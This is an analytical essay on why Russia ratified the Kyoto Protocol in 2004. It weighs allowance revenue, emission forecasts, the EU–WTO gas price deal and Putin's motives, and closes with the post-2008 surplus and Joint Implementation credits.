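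Even a small fall in fuel prices could outweigh the income from allowances. Russia's gas exports were worth $10 billion in 1997. At that level, a 1.5% fall in price would cost $150 million a year, equal to the low estimate of allowance revenue from 2004. Losses on oil exports would add to this.

Gas might have been an exception. Strukova, Golub and colleagues (2004) argued in *New Environmental Policy and Realisation of Kyoto Protocol in Russia*, published by a Moscow economic institute, that limits on carbon dioxide would make European power companies switch from coal to gas and pay more for it. Burning gas releases 2.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of oil equivalent and burning coal releases 3.9, so replacing coal with gas saves 1.6 allowances per tonne of oil equivalent. The researchers calculated that with allowances at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, buyers could pay about $65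 more for 1,000 cubic metres of gas.

Their reasoning is sound, but $50 was several times what most models predicted without US participation. At $5, the same calculation gives a premium of $6.50. They expected the European price to stay high because the EU would limit imports of allowances. That would have helped Russia's gas exporters and hurt its allowance sales, and the income from gas and from allowances would have gone to different people. Bernard and colleagues reported that the Russian energy lobby was interested in foreign investment in its own sector but not in payments to the government for surplus allowances.

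Refusing to ratify would have spared Russia these fuel losses only if its customers had then dropped their climate policies. The EU had already begun to limit its emissions, so some of the fall in fuel demand would have happened anyway. The models cannot show how much, because they compare a world with the treaty to one without climate policy.

### Would the limit have held back growth?

All these estimates assumed that Russia would have allowances to spare, which Andrei Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser, denied. According to Henry and Sundstrom, his Institute of Economic Analysis claimed in August 2004 that Russia could stay below its 1990 emissions until 2012 only if its economy grew no more than 1.25% a year. The government wanted to double GDP in ten years, which takes growth of 7.2% a year. If Illarionov was right, Russia would have to buy allowances or slow its economy, and abatement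 would be the largest item in the calculation.

*On Costs and Benefits of Russia's Participation in the Kyoto Protocol* (Digas, Maksimov and Schrattenholzer, 2009) sets out the assumptions behind the institute's forecasts. The institute considered economic growth of 5.0%, 6.2%, 6.7% and 7.2% a year, and in every case assumed that energy efficiency would improve by 2.0% a year, so that emissions would grow at roughly the difference between the two rates. On this basis it expected Russia's emissions to pass their 1990 level around 2010.

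The result depends on where the calculation starts. Strukova and colleagues put Russia's carbon dioxide emissions in 2003 at 67–69% of the 1990 level. Starting from 69%, growth of 7.2% and an efficiency gain of 2.0% raise emissions by about 5.1% a year:

| Year | Emissions as a share of the 1990 level |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 88% |
| 2009 | 93% |
| 2010 | 97% |
| 2011 | 102% |
| 2012 | 108% |
| Average, 2008–2012 | 98% |

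Emissions pass the 1990 level in 2011. But the treaty limited total emissions over the five years, and that total stays about 2% under the limit even with the institute's fastest projected growth and slowest projected efficiency gains. Forest credits would have let Russia emit somewhat more.

The claim about 1.25% growth is even harder to defend. Emissions were at 69% of their 1990 level in 2003, so they could rise by 4.2% a year and reach that level only in 2012. If efficiency improved by 2.0% a year, the economy could grow by about 6.3% a year over the same period. For growth of 1.25% to use up the allowances by 2012, emissions would have had to grow more than three times as fast as the economy.

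Strukova and colleagues found that from 1998 to 2002, Russia's emissions rose by only 0.42% for every 1% of economic growth. At 7% growth, this means that emissions per unit of GDP were falling by almost 4% a year. That is about twice the rate that Illarionov's institute assumed, and this difference accounts for most of the disagreement.

The improvement might continue, because Russian industry emitted 3.8 times as much per dollar of GDP as the leading European economies, according to Henry and Sundstrom, and so had a lot of room to become more efficient. But Russia was recovering from a collapse, and such growth does not last. Strukova and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that emissions would rise faster relative to GDP once growth slowed. In the case they worked through, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and emissions reached 83–86% of the 1990 level in 2010. With steady growth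 of 7.1%, they also got 86%. Even when they raised the starting figure by 10% and assumed that emissions would respond more strongly to growth, they got 94%.

Economists at Environmental Defense, an American environmental group, responded to Illarionov's paper. They estimated that if Russia doubled its GDP by 2012, its emissions would reach 86% of the limit, and that there was zero probability of exceeding the limit. Henry and Sundstrom report that World Bank economists also questioned Illarionov's model.

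These estimates are not all independent. Environmental Defense campaigned for ratification, and one of its economists, Alexander Golub, co-wrote the study by Strukova and colleagues. "Zero probability" was too strong. In one of that study's scenarios, market reforms stall, energy stays cheap and companies replace old equipment with the same kind. Strukova and colleagues say Russia could then be short by up to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years, although the yearly emissions they give for this case would still leave a surplus. Even a shortage of that size would have been a little over 1% of the assigned amount.

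Sources with less at stake reached similar conclusions. The highest-emission scenario in the Russian government's report to the UN climate convention, submitted at the end of 2002, put emissions at 93% of the 1990 level in 2012 and slightly above it in 2015. Digas and colleagues ran a global energy model with several combinations of growth and efficiency, including the official goal of doubling GDP, and concluded that Russia's emissions would pass their 1990 level before the end of 2012 only in strongly pessimistic scenarios. Their study appeared too late to influence the decision, but it supports the critics' main point that Russia was very unlikely to need more allowances in the first commitment period than it had.

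Illarionov's warning was more convincing for the years after 2012. If fast growth continued and later limits stayed at the 1990 level, Russia would eventually have to cut emissions or buy allowances. Russia had some protection because it could save allowances from the first period and veto its own later limits. Still, a cautious government had a reason not to sell the whole surplus at once.

### What was left to bargain over

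By 2004, the treaty was likely to cost Russia almost nothing in abatement and to bring in a modest income from allowances, with some risk to its fuel exports. This gave Russia a reason not to reject the treaty, but little reason to hurry. The first commitment period was still more than three years away, so another year's delay would have cost Russia little allowance income. The EU had more to lose from waiting. Bernard and colleagues had predicted in 2003 that Russia was unlikely to hurry if it could not find buyers for its surplus or investors for its energy sector.

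Help with joining the World Trade Organization could have been worth much more to Russia than the allowances. The Russian researcher Vladimir Kotov, whom Henry and Sundstrom quote, judged that the economic benefits of membership were several times larger than what Russia might lose by exceeding its Kyoto limit. If he was right, a trade concession could have made ratification worthwhile even if Illarionov's forecast was correct.

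## What interviews and public statements show about why Russia ratified

Russia promised in 2002 to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, but its parliament did not vote to do so until October 2004, five months after the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. Henry and Sundstrom, who interviewed people involved in the debate, attribute the decision mainly to this trade deal and to President Putin's wish to look like a reliable partner to Europe. Neither side formally acknowledged a bargain, but what officials said in 2004 makes a link very likely. The surplus allowances made ratification cheap, but Russia had them throughout the delay, so they cannot explain why it ratified in 2004.

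### Promises and second thoughts

At a summit in Brussels on 3 October 2001, Russia and the EU announced they would work together towards early ratification. In April 2002 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov told his cabinet that Russia should ratify, and many observers expected ratification before the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg that September. Russia did not ratify by then, but Kasyanov promised in Johannesburg that it would do so "in the very near future", according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya.

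But at the same summit Mukhamed Tsikanov, a deputy minister of economic development and trade, said that Russia might not ratify because it had no economic interest in the treaty, although it still planned to do so. *Russia* (2004), a study of the ratification process, cites a newspaper report in which he said that Russia was losing its economic reasons to ratify because of the American position.

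Russian newspapers changed their tone at about the same time. *A great ecological power in global climate policy?* (2010) analysed 394 articles on climate policy from five Moscow dailies, published between 2000 and 2004. Before Johannesburg, the newspapers assumed Russia would take part, and afterwards they asked whether Russia would benefit. The share of articles that focused on relations with the EU rose from 7% up to 2002 to 18% in 2003 and 32% in 2004. The newspapers usually stayed close to the government's line in those years, so these figures are better evidence of what officials were talking about than of public opinion.

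European pressure grew during 2003. Margot Wallström, the EU environment commissioner, went to Moscow in March with the Greek and Italian environment ministers, and in September the French president, Jacques Chirac, urged Putin to ratify. Putin had a good occasion to commit to this at the World Conference on Climate Change, which opened in Moscow on 29 September. The organisers had meant it to be the first meeting of the Protocol's parties. Putin told the delegates that his government was still studying the question and would decide in line with Russia's national interests. He joked that in a warmer climate Russians would spend less on fur coats and harvest more grain, though he also mentioned droughts and floods. Joke Waller-Hunter, who headed the UN climate secretariat, said she had hoped for a ratification date.

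In early December Putin's chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, went further and announced that Putin had told a meeting that Russia would not ratify the Protocol "in its present form". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that opposed the treaty, took the refusal at face value in its commentary *Russia Isn't Bluffing on Kyoto*. Less than a year later Russia ratified the same text.

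Putin also had a reason to wait until after the parliamentary election of December 2003. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*, an analysis from May 2004, the treaty had many opponents in the State Duma, and submitting it before the election would have been risky. Nationalists objected to "selling our clean air", and deputies close to metal exporters and oil companies lobbied against it. That obstacle disappeared when Putin's party, United Russia, won the election.

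### Two opponents close to the president

Illarionov had warned about economic growth, and by April 2004 he was also comparing the treaty to the Gulag and Auschwitz. Yuri Izrael, Russia's leading climatologist and director of the Global Climate and Ecology Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, doubted that human emissions were a significant cause of warming. He led an Academy report to Putin that called the Protocol scientifically unfounded, and he asked Putin to revoke Russia's signature. But in 2003 more than 250 members of the Academy signed a petition for ratification.

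Both men mattered because Putin listened to them, and many people assumed that Illarionov was speaking for him. An insider at the economics ministry told Henry and Sundstrom that opinion among the ministries was roughly balanced at first. After Illarionov began his public attacks, officials fell silent or turned against the treaty. When Putin announced in the autumn of 2004 that he intended to ratify, almost every ministry came out in favour, and afterwards hardly any spokesperson would admit that their ministry had ever wavered. The ministries' statements about Kyoto in these years therefore mostly reflect what officials thought Putin wanted.

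Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think that the fierce criticism was in all likelihood part of a strategy to win concessions from the EU, but Illarionov's behaviour suggests that he meant what he said. A week after the trade deal he told The Economist (2004) that his opinion had not changed, and he was still attacking the treaty after Russia had ratified it, when there was nothing left to bargain for. Putin could still use his sincere opposition, because letting his own adviser denounce the treaty did Putin little harm and made it easier to believe that Russia might refuse to ratify.

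Nobody outside the Kremlin could force a decision either way. In a 2003 survey for Greenpeace, 81% of 1,000 respondents had never heard of the Protocol, although the pollsters concentrated on remote towns that get less news. The mining company Norilsk Nickel and oil companies such as Yukos opposed the treaty, while the electricity company RAO UES, the state-dominated gas company Gazprom and the main employers' association supported it, as did an advisory council of regional governors.

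### What the EU asked for and what it accepted

Russia had applied to join the world trade system in 1993 and had to agree terms with every WTO member that wanted talks. The EU, its largest trading partner, was the biggest obstacle, according to The Economist. The EU's main complaint was that Russian factories paid about a quarter of the price Russia charged Europe for gas, which gave Russian exporters of metals and chemicals an unfair advantage. In October 2003 the EU set six conditions for its consent, all about opening Russia's energy market, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor.

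Press accounts disagree about how far the EU wanted the gas price to rise. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) and DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* both report a demand for world-level energy prices. The Economist puts the original target at the export price, over $100 per 1,000 cubic metres. An article on the site of Bellona, an environmental organisation, puts the demand at five times the current price, or about $135–140. But shortly before the May summit, a spokeswoman for Pascal Lamy, the EU trade commissioner, made the more modest demand that the price at least cover the cost of production and a minimum profit. European Sources Online reproduces her remarks.

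Lamy and the Russian economics minister, German Gref, signed the agreement in Moscow on 21 May 2004. *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), the official announcement as carried in English by a Dutch parliamentary news site, gives the agreed prices. AFP attributes the same figures to the European Commission.

| Issue | What the EU had wanted | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
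| Gas price for Russian industry, then $27–28 per 1,000 cubic metres | From cost plus a minimum profit to five times the current price, depending on the account | $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010 |
| Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports | An end to it | The monopoly stays |
| Gas pipelines | Access for foreign companies | More access for independent producers |
| Banking and insurance | Freedom for EU companies to open branches | Russia refused |

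The agreement also capped Russia's average import tariff on industrial goods at 7.6% and gave Russia until 2013 to reform the charges that EU airlines paid for flying over Siberia.

Western European countries were paying $110 for Russian gas, according to AFP, so the 2010 price was about half the export price. Russia had to raise its industrial price by 10–13% a year to reach the 2010 price. Six weeks earlier, Anders Åslund, an economist at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, had suggested a compromise in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* (Åslund, 2004). He proposed increases of about 20% a year for five or six years, which would have brought the price to roughly $67–84.

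The Commission's text also commits Russia to a gas price that covers costs, profits and investment in new fields, as Lamy's spokeswoman had asked. The EU gave up a lot compared with the demand in most press reports, but very little on price compared with its own last public position, so any retreat had mostly taken place before the summit. Russia's promise was binding, but it already planned such prices under its own energy strategy, which the government had confirmed in August 2003.

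Åslund also thought the EU's case for higher prices was weak. Russia argued that the demands went beyond WTO rules, and the EU had not opened up its own gas market. Gas is so expensive to transport that there was no world price for Russian prices to match. The EU may therefore have given up demands it could not have won anyway. The Economist nonetheless called the result a big win for Russia. Lamy admitted in Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004) that the EU had not obtained what it wanted.

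According to the announcement, higher gas prices would make Russian industry use energy more efficiently and so support the Kyoto goals. A faster price rise would probably have limited Russia's emissions more than its Kyoto target, which required no cuts. By conceding a slower rise, the EU gave up some emission reductions in Russia in return for a treaty that would bind the other states.

### How the two issues became linked

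On the day Russia and the EU signed their WTO deal, Putin himself linked it to Kyoto. In the translation in Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004), he said that the EU had "met us halfway" on the WTO and that this had helped Moscow's attitude to ratification. In AFP's version, the EU had "made concessions". He promised to speed up ratification but set no date. He said that Russia still had several concerns and that he could not guarantee the outcome because the decision belonged to parliament. His party controlled parliament, so deferring to it mainly kept his options open. Henry and Sundstrom report that he also denied there was a formal bargain.

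Other officials had talked about such a link for months. On 28 January 2004 Günter Verheugen, the EU commissioner for enlargement, told a committee of the German parliament that there were signs that Russia wanted to link the WTO talks to ratification. According to the minutes, which Douma and Ratsiborinskaya quote, he described a political package rather than a formal condition, and said Russia seemed to hope that ratifying would lower the requirements for joining the WTO. He said this nearly four months before the deal, so he was not interpreting it in hindsight. But the minutes only summarise his words and do not show whether any Russian official had told him this.

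Russian officials sent mixed signals just before the summit. Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Putin's envoy to the EU, said that ratification depended on whether Russia's interests were satisfied in other areas, such as the WTO. A Kremlin source said that Kyoto would not be on the agenda. Aleksei Kokorin, who ran the climate programme of WWF-Russia, told Eurasia Daily Monitor that Gref's ministry had wanted to bargain with Kyoto to speed up the WTO application. According to Henry and Sundstrom, the ministry became less keen on the treaty in 2002, when it realized that the energy ministry might get control of the trading and project schemes. Both accounts may be true, since a ministry with little to gain from the treaty itself had more reason to trade it for something else.

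European officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip, but VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that European officials had long accused Russia of using it as one. Both statements could be accurate if Russia only hinted at a trade. The officials also had a reason to deny a trade, because European fertiliser manufacturers had complained about cheap Russian gas and would not have liked to hear that the EU had dropped their demands for the sake of a climate treaty.

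Alexander Golub, the economist from Environmental Defense, gave the most specific account of how the two sides reached an understanding. He told Henry and Sundstrom in 2005 that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world-level gas prices. The EU did stop insisting, which fits his account. But he is the only source the study cites for it, and he had an interest in showing that his organisation had influence.

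The Commission also did not need a go-between to think of the exchange, since Åslund proposed it in a newspaper article on 6 April 2004. He argued that ratification would cost Russia nothing, that Russia needed to offer the EU something in return for easier WTO terms, and that the United States had hardly anything to offer instead. A few weeks later, seven Green candidates for the European Parliament urged the Commission to use the WTO talks to insist on ratification (Agence Europe 2004). That autumn, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported a claim by the Russian analyst Boris Makarenko that both sides had agreed on the exchange in advance. He may have been right, but the RFE/RL report does not explain the basis for his claim.

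A statistical study of the treaty's ratification, also titled *The Kyoto Protocol*, found that the EU had offered separate incentives, such as EU membership, to most participants, not only Russia.

### From the summit to the Duma vote, and to the WTO

The EU signed first, and Russia had four more months to decide. An economist in Moscow told VOA he was surprised that Russia had not had to ratify immediately. Putin and his cabinet decided in favour of ratification in September 2004. Shortly before Russia ratified, Gref said that the Kremlin saw ratification mainly as a symbolic gesture that would improve Russia's image. On 22 October the Duma approved the treaty by 334 votes to 73, with two abstentions, and the remaining steps met no obstacles.

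Russia could have gone back on its word after the EU had signed, but that would have been unwise because WTO members, including the EU, still had to agree on the final terms of accession in a joint working party. Russia also had another summit with the EU on 11 November, by which time it had ratified.

Russia did not join the WTO until 2012, the last year of Kyoto's first commitment period. According to Agence Europe, in May 2004 Putin hoped to agree all the terms by the end of that year, and Lamy expected accession in 2006 at the earliest. The EU could withdraw its objections but could not give Russia membership, because Russia still needed agreements with the United States, China and others. Putin got much less than he had hoped for if he ratified in order to join quickly. He may instead have wanted the EU's consent on easy terms, which he had already received in full before the Duma voted.

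The delay also lowers the value of WTO membership, which Kotov had estimated at several times Russia's possible losses under Kyoto. Russia had to wait eight years for the benefits, and in 2004 nobody could be sure they would come.

### What the interviews found

Henry and Sundstrom's study is the most detailed attempt to explain Putin's decision to ratify. They interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington, most or all of them in the summer of 2005, and compared the interviews with press reports and official statements. They concluded that both the delay and the decision had more to do with gains in other areas of foreign policy and with Russia's reputation than with income from the treaty.

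Two of the cited experts doubted the money mattered. Yuri Safonov, an economist in Moscow, thought the treaty's benefits looked small next to Russia's oil income. Viktor Danilov-Danilian, a former head of the state ecology committee, had written that the authorities had no interest in what Russia could earn from allowances and joint projects. Others stressed Putin's image abroad. Alexander Kosarikov, deputy chairman of the Duma's ecology committee, said the main reason was Putin's wish not to drift away from European politics. Safonov also recalled that European leaders kept calling and writing to Putin to ask why Russia had not ratified.

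Campaigners prompted some of those calls. Kokorin said that WWF-Russia had asked its European offices to get leaders such as Chirac and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, to raise the matter with Putin as friends. He thought the campaign would have failed without this network. WWF also published more than a hundred articles in favour of ratification and at times had up to fifteen contractors working inside Russian ministries.

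Henry and Sundstrom argue that Putin would have ratified much earlier if he had cared mostly about looking like a good European partner. They therefore see the WTO concession as an extra incentive that, combined with his concern for Russia's reputation, led him to ratify. Kokorin thought Putin had favoured the treaty all along but moved slowly because he wanted to be sure its opponents were wrong.

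Putin could delay ratification because hardly anyone at home could punish him for it. Henry and Sundstrom describe a system in which both houses of parliament passed almost everything he endorsed, and the constitution barred him from a third term. He could make contradictory statements for two years and then decide on foreign policy grounds. This explanation fits the autumn of 2004 better than the year before, when he still faced a parliamentary election and his own re-election in March 2004.

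The interviews are useful, but they come mostly from supporters of ratification. Of the nine interviewees the study cites on ratification, at least five worked for or with environmental groups that had campaigned for it, and a sixth led a business coalition that supported it. None belonged to Putin's staff or the European Commission, and Illarionov and Izrael appear only through their public statements. All the interviews took place after ratification, so knowledge of the WTO deal could easily have shaped what people remembered. Henry and Sundstrom describe the details of the decision as "somewhat opaque", and they infer Putin's motives mainly from the sequence of events and the views of outside observers.

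### The case for economic motives

In openDemocracy's *Climate policy according to Gazprom*, by contrast, Morena Skalamera, a researcher on energy politics at Harvard, regards WTO membership as a background matter and Russia's direct gains from the treaty as the main reason it joined. She considers the extra forest credits that Russia won in the negotiations the decisive concession, and Gazprom the decisive lobbyist.

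Gazprom had several reasons to want the treaty. Foreign investors in joint projects would help pay to renovate its pipelines, and selling unused allowances would bring in more money. Other Kyoto states would also burn more gas in place of dirtier fuels. Skalamera cites an EU study's estimate that the EU's emissions trading system could raise European gas demand by as much as 6% in 2008–2012. Gazprom also had good access to the Kremlin, because Dmitry Medvedev was chairman of its board and Putin's chief of staff.

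This account is weakest on dates and sums. Russia received the larger forest credit in 2001, three years before it ratified. Skalamera's figure for the total benefit, about $10 billion a year, also appears in *A great ecological power in global climate policy?*, which traces it to a 2002 work by Kotov. The figure includes joint projects and extra foreign investment as well as allowance sales, and the 2004 forecast for allowance sales alone was at most $2 billion a year. Skalamera also writes that Gazprom was the most insistent lobbyist by mid-2004, but Putin had already promised to speed up ratification by then. Companies, like ministries, may partly have been following his lead, although Gazprom was already backing joint projects in May.

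Gazprom's role shows that the two explanations overlap. The EU had wanted to end the company's export monopoly, but the WTO deal left it in place. According to Euromoney's *EU clears path to WTO accession*, Gref had promised only not to raise Russia's 30% export tariff. A government that listened to Gazprom would have liked both the trade deal and the treaty, so evidence of the company's influence cannot show which of them mattered more.

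Danilov-Danilian told Russia in Global Affairs, a foreign policy journal, that the treaty would be very useful to Russia even without trade in allowances, because joint projects would bring investment. He expected "no rain of gold". But he thought the authorities cared little about such benefits, which suggests that there was a good economic case and the government was not acting on it.

Tipton (2008), in *Why did Russia ratify the Kyoto protocol?*, finds some support for both views, concluding that economic motives came first but that a mix of outside and domestic pressures later shaped the outcome.

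### Which explanation fits the two-year wait

Between the Johannesburg summit in September 2002 and the Moscow conference a year later, there is little sign that Russia was holding out for a WTO deal. WTO members stepped up their work on Russia's application only in 2003, and the EU set its six energy conditions that October. In 2002, officials gave economic reasons for the delay. The American withdrawal had made the allowances worth much less, Illarionov was warning that Russia might not have any to spare, and ministries were competing for control of the schemes. The doubtful value of the surplus explains why Russia lost interest in ratifying quickly, but it cannot explain why interest returned in 2004, when nothing made the allowances more valuable.

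The WTO explanation fits the next stage much better. Russia took its hardest line on Kyoto between the autumn of 2003 and the spring of 2004, while it was negotiating with the EU over gas, and Putin softened on the day the EU signed the WTO deal. Concern for Russia's image made outright refusal unattractive throughout, but Putin did not take his best chance to impress the world, at the conference he hosted.

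The influence of relations with Washington is harder to judge. Natalia Olefirenko of Greenpeace Russia thought that Putin had begun to backpedal after meeting President Bush in 2003 because he did not want to damage that relationship. But Bush still rejected Kyoto when Russia ratified it in the autumn of 2004, and Russia still needed American consent to join the WTO. If Putin had worried much about annoying Washington, he would have had good reason not to revive the treaty then. Concern for the relationship may have added to the delay, but it does not explain why Russia eventually ratified.

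The elections explain the timing almost as well as the WTO does. Both elections were over by March 2004, so Putin could then submit the treaty at little political risk. Ten countries joined the EU on 1 May 2004, and in the weeks before, Russia and the EU also negotiated over tariffs, steel and the transit of goods to the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Kyoto may therefore have been part of a wider settlement in which gas prices were only the most visible item.

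The order of events does not show what would have happened without the concession. Putin may have intended to ratify after the elections anyway, in which case Russia won the concession for something it was going to do. The EU may also have been ready to drop its demands on gas without getting anything on Kyoto. Records of what Putin's staff and the Commission told each other before 21 May could help answer this, but interviews with outsiders and public statements cannot.

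The surplus still mattered to the bargain because it kept the cost of ratifying low. If Russia's target had required real emission cuts, Putin would have had to weigh easier trade terms against a cost to the whole economy, and Illarionov's warnings would have been much harder to dismiss.

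## What emission and trading records show after ratification

In the first commitment period, 2008–2012, Russia's greenhouse gas emissions were about a third below its limit, and it ended the period with roughly 5.7 billion spare allowances. It apparently sold none of them directly, but it issued 266 million credits for emission-cutting projects. The credits may have earned about €1 billion, though most of the projects probably did little to reduce emissions. Russia then refused a target for the second commitment period, 2013–2020, and could no longer use or sell its remaining allowances.

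### How far Russia stayed below its limit

Russia's assigned amount was 16.617 billion tonnes. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute working paper, estimates the surplus over Russia's reported emissions at about 5.7 billion tonnes, or 34% of the assigned amount. Russia therefore emitted about 10.9 billion tonnes over the five years, an average of 2.18 billion a year.

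Every state with a target met it in the end. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found from the final emission data that only nine of the 36 states that took part fully had emitted more than their limits. Those nine covered the excess with units from abroad. Russia stayed within its limit. In its later pledge under the Paris Agreement, Russia mentions this and presents its new target as more ambitious.

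The global recession added little to the surplus. *The Phantom Menace* (2012), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, puts Russian emissions at 2.24 billion tonnes in 2008 and 2.13 billion in 2009. If emissions had stayed at the 2008 level through 2012, Russia would still have had a surplus of about 5.4 billion allowances.

Almost every forecast of Russian emissions was too high, including those by economists who wanted Russia to ratify. The most accurate, cited by Victor and colleagues, came from the US Energy Information Administration. In 1999 it forecast that the former Soviet Union's emissions in 2010 would be 324 million tonnes of carbon below the Kyoto limit of just over 1 billion tonnes.

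| Forecast | Emissions as a share of the 1990 level |
|---|---|
| Illarionov's institute (2004), fastest growth it considered | 98% on average, 2008–2012 |
| Russian government (2002), highest scenario | 93% in 2012 |
| Strukova and colleagues (2004), main estimates | 83–86% in 2010 |
| Victor and colleagues (2001), middle scenario | 73% on average, 2008–2012 |
| US Energy Information Administration (1999), former Soviet Union | 68% in 2010 |
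| Actual Russian emissions | 66% on average, 2008–2012 |

Illarionov's warning that Russia would run out of allowances was the least accurate prediction. On his institute's assumptions, emissions could have grown by about 5% a year, but they rose by about 5% in total between 2004 and 2008, before the recession could have had much effect.

The forecasts mostly counted only carbon dioxide, while the treaty counts several gases, so comparing them in tonnes is misleading. The middle scenario gave Russia a surplus of 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, against an actual surplus of 5.7 billion tonnes for all gases. Victor and colleagues put Russia's fossil fuel emissions in 1990 at 650 million tonnes of carbon a year. If these fell by the same 34% as total emissions, the comparable surplus is:

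650 million × 5 years × 34% × 3.67 = about 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide

Victor and colleagues underestimated the fall in emissions by about 0.8 billion tonnes. The remaining gap of roughly 1.6 billion tonnes comes from the other greenhouse gases, sources other than fuel, and the later upward revision of Russia's base-year emissions.

### A market with almost no buyers

In September 2012 Point Carbon estimated that states would together end the period with 13.1 billion spare allowances, including 5.9 billion in Russia, 2.6 billion in Ukraine and 0.75 billion in Poland. Its estimate for Russia is slightly higher than that of Kollmuss and colleagues because Point Carbon still had to forecast part of the emissions. Only Switzerland and Iceland would be meaningfully short of allowances, by 11.5 million between them. Canada would have been short by 502.5 million if it had not withdrawn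 from the treaty in late 2011.

That gives more than 1,100 spare allowances for every one that a state still needed. This ratio overstates the imbalance somewhat, because Point Carbon subtracted purchases that governments had already arranged or were likely to make. It also credited governments with the permits that companies had left over in the EU Emissions Trading System, which limits emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Without those company permits, Spain, Italy and five smaller EU states were short by 223 million tonnes. Adding the Swiss and Icelandic figures brings demand to about 235 million tonnes, which is still about 2% of the remaining surplus.

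The American withdrawal explains less of the surplus than the forecasts of 2001–2003 suggested. According to Shishlov and colleagues, the states in the treaty emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limits. If the United States and Canada had taken part, Russia would have had two rich potential customers, but the surplus would have fallen by only 1 billion tonnes a year, to 1.4 billion.

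Some states did pay for allowances. By mid-2012 Point Carbon had counted 56 deals covering 314 million units. Deals took months to negotiate, followed no standard contract, and usually had secret terms. Because of this secrecy, the volumes and prices are estimates. Japanese companies bought 37% of the units, and the Japanese and Spanish governments were the other large buyers. The Czech Republic sold about a third, followed by Estonia and Ukraine. The EU's new member states made about 85% of all sales. Grubb had predicted in the early 2000s that European buyers would turn first to the countries joining the EU.

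He had also predicted that buyers would insist on Green Investment Schemes, and every known sale took that form. The schemes had no common rules, so each contract set its own terms. Because sellers promised to spend the money on the environment, buyers could justify the purchase to voters or shareholders even though allowances were abundant. This worked only while prices were high enough to fund real projects. By 2012 some sellers complained that prices were getting too low for that, and some refused deals that might damage their schemes' reputation.

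The table applies the prices Point Carbon reported to Russia's whole surplus of 5.7 billion allowances.

| Time | Price per allowance | Value of Russia's surplus at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2008 | €14 | €80 billion |
| 2009 | about €10 | €57 billion |
| Late 2011 | about €6 | €34 billion |
| Mid-2012 | under €2 | under €11.4 billion |

Russia could never have earned these sums. All sellers together had sold 314 million units, equal to 5.5% of Russia's surplus. Even at €15 each, the highest price reported, those units would have brought in less than €5 billion. Victor and colleagues had thought $50 per tonne of carbon realistic, or about $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The first deals came close to that price, but only because sellers offered a tiny part of what they had.

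### Why Russia did not sell its allowances directly

Records from Russia's registry, the electronic account that holds its units, show that the country could have sold only a small part of its surplus in the early years. At the end of 2010, Russia reported that the registry still held 16,612,888,920 allowances, 4.2 million fewer than it had received. Russia had probably converted the missing allowances into project credits, since it approved its first projects that year. Even if it sold them all directly, they made up less than 0.1% of the surplus.

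By the autumn of 2012, according to Point Carbon, all the eastern European states with a surplus except Russia had sold allowances or were negotiating sales. Point Carbon thought Russia was unlikely to sell any in the first commitment period because of "domestic political reasons", which it did not specify. States could still settle their accounts until November 2015, but by then there was little demand and prices were very low.

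One possible explanation is that the Russian government did not care enough to organise sales. Kollmuss and colleagues report that ministries fought over control of Joint Implementation, the scheme for project credits, and that climate policy had never been a priority for the government. Russia adopted rules for Joint Implementation in 2007, replaced them in 2009 and approved no projects until 2010. A Green Investment Scheme would have needed similar work and the agreement of the same ministries.

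Russia could probably have found a buyer for some allowances if it had tried in 2008 or 2009. Kollmuss and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some governments hesitated to buy from states with a very large surplus, but Ukraine had such a surplus and still made two deals in 2009. Political scandals and a five-month suspension from trading over faulty emission reports later hurt Ukraine's prospects for further sales.

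Russia may have been holding the allowances for later. According to Carbon Market Watch, it still expected in July 2012 that it could sell its surplus after that year. Economic modelling studies from 2001–2003 had also recommended restricting sales, but even in those models Russia and its neighbours sold between a fifth and a half of the surplus. If Russia was withholding allowances to support the price, it left the sales to the Czech Republic and Estonia, and the price collapsed anyway. Government neglect fits the record better than a pricing strategy, though the evidence is thin.

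Victor and colleagues had expected Russia to sell its surplus quickly, because they thought other governments would take away whatever it left unused. Russia did not sell quickly, but the risk of losing the unused surplus was real.

### How Joint Implementation turned surplus into usable credits

Russia did sell part of its surplus as credits from Joint Implementation projects. The host state issues one credit for each tonne a project saves and must convert one of its own allowances into each credit, so the total number of units stays the same.

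Companies in the EU Emissions Trading System could cover their emissions with credits but not with Kyoto allowances. Shishlov, Bellassen and Leguet (2012) found in *Joint Implementation* that credits sold for up to 50% more than allowances, so a state could profit by converting allowances into credits.

The conversion was supposed to give host states a reason to issue credits only for real reductions. Suppose a state has 10,000 allowances and would emit 12,000 tonnes if it did nothing, so it must cut 2,000 tonnes. If it issues 1,000 credits to projects that would have gone ahead anyway, it has 9,000 allowances left and must cut 3,000 tonnes. The extra cut offsets the credits, so global emissions do not rise.

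The safeguard fails if the state would emit only 6,000 tonnes. After issuing the 1,000 worthless credits, it still has 9,000 allowances, so it does not have to cut anything, while the buyer of the credits can emit 1,000 tonnes more. By March 2014, more than 95% of all Joint Implementation credits had come from states that, before the period began, could expect a large surplus. Kollmuss and colleagues counted a state in this group if its 2003–2007 emissions were more than 20% below its limit.

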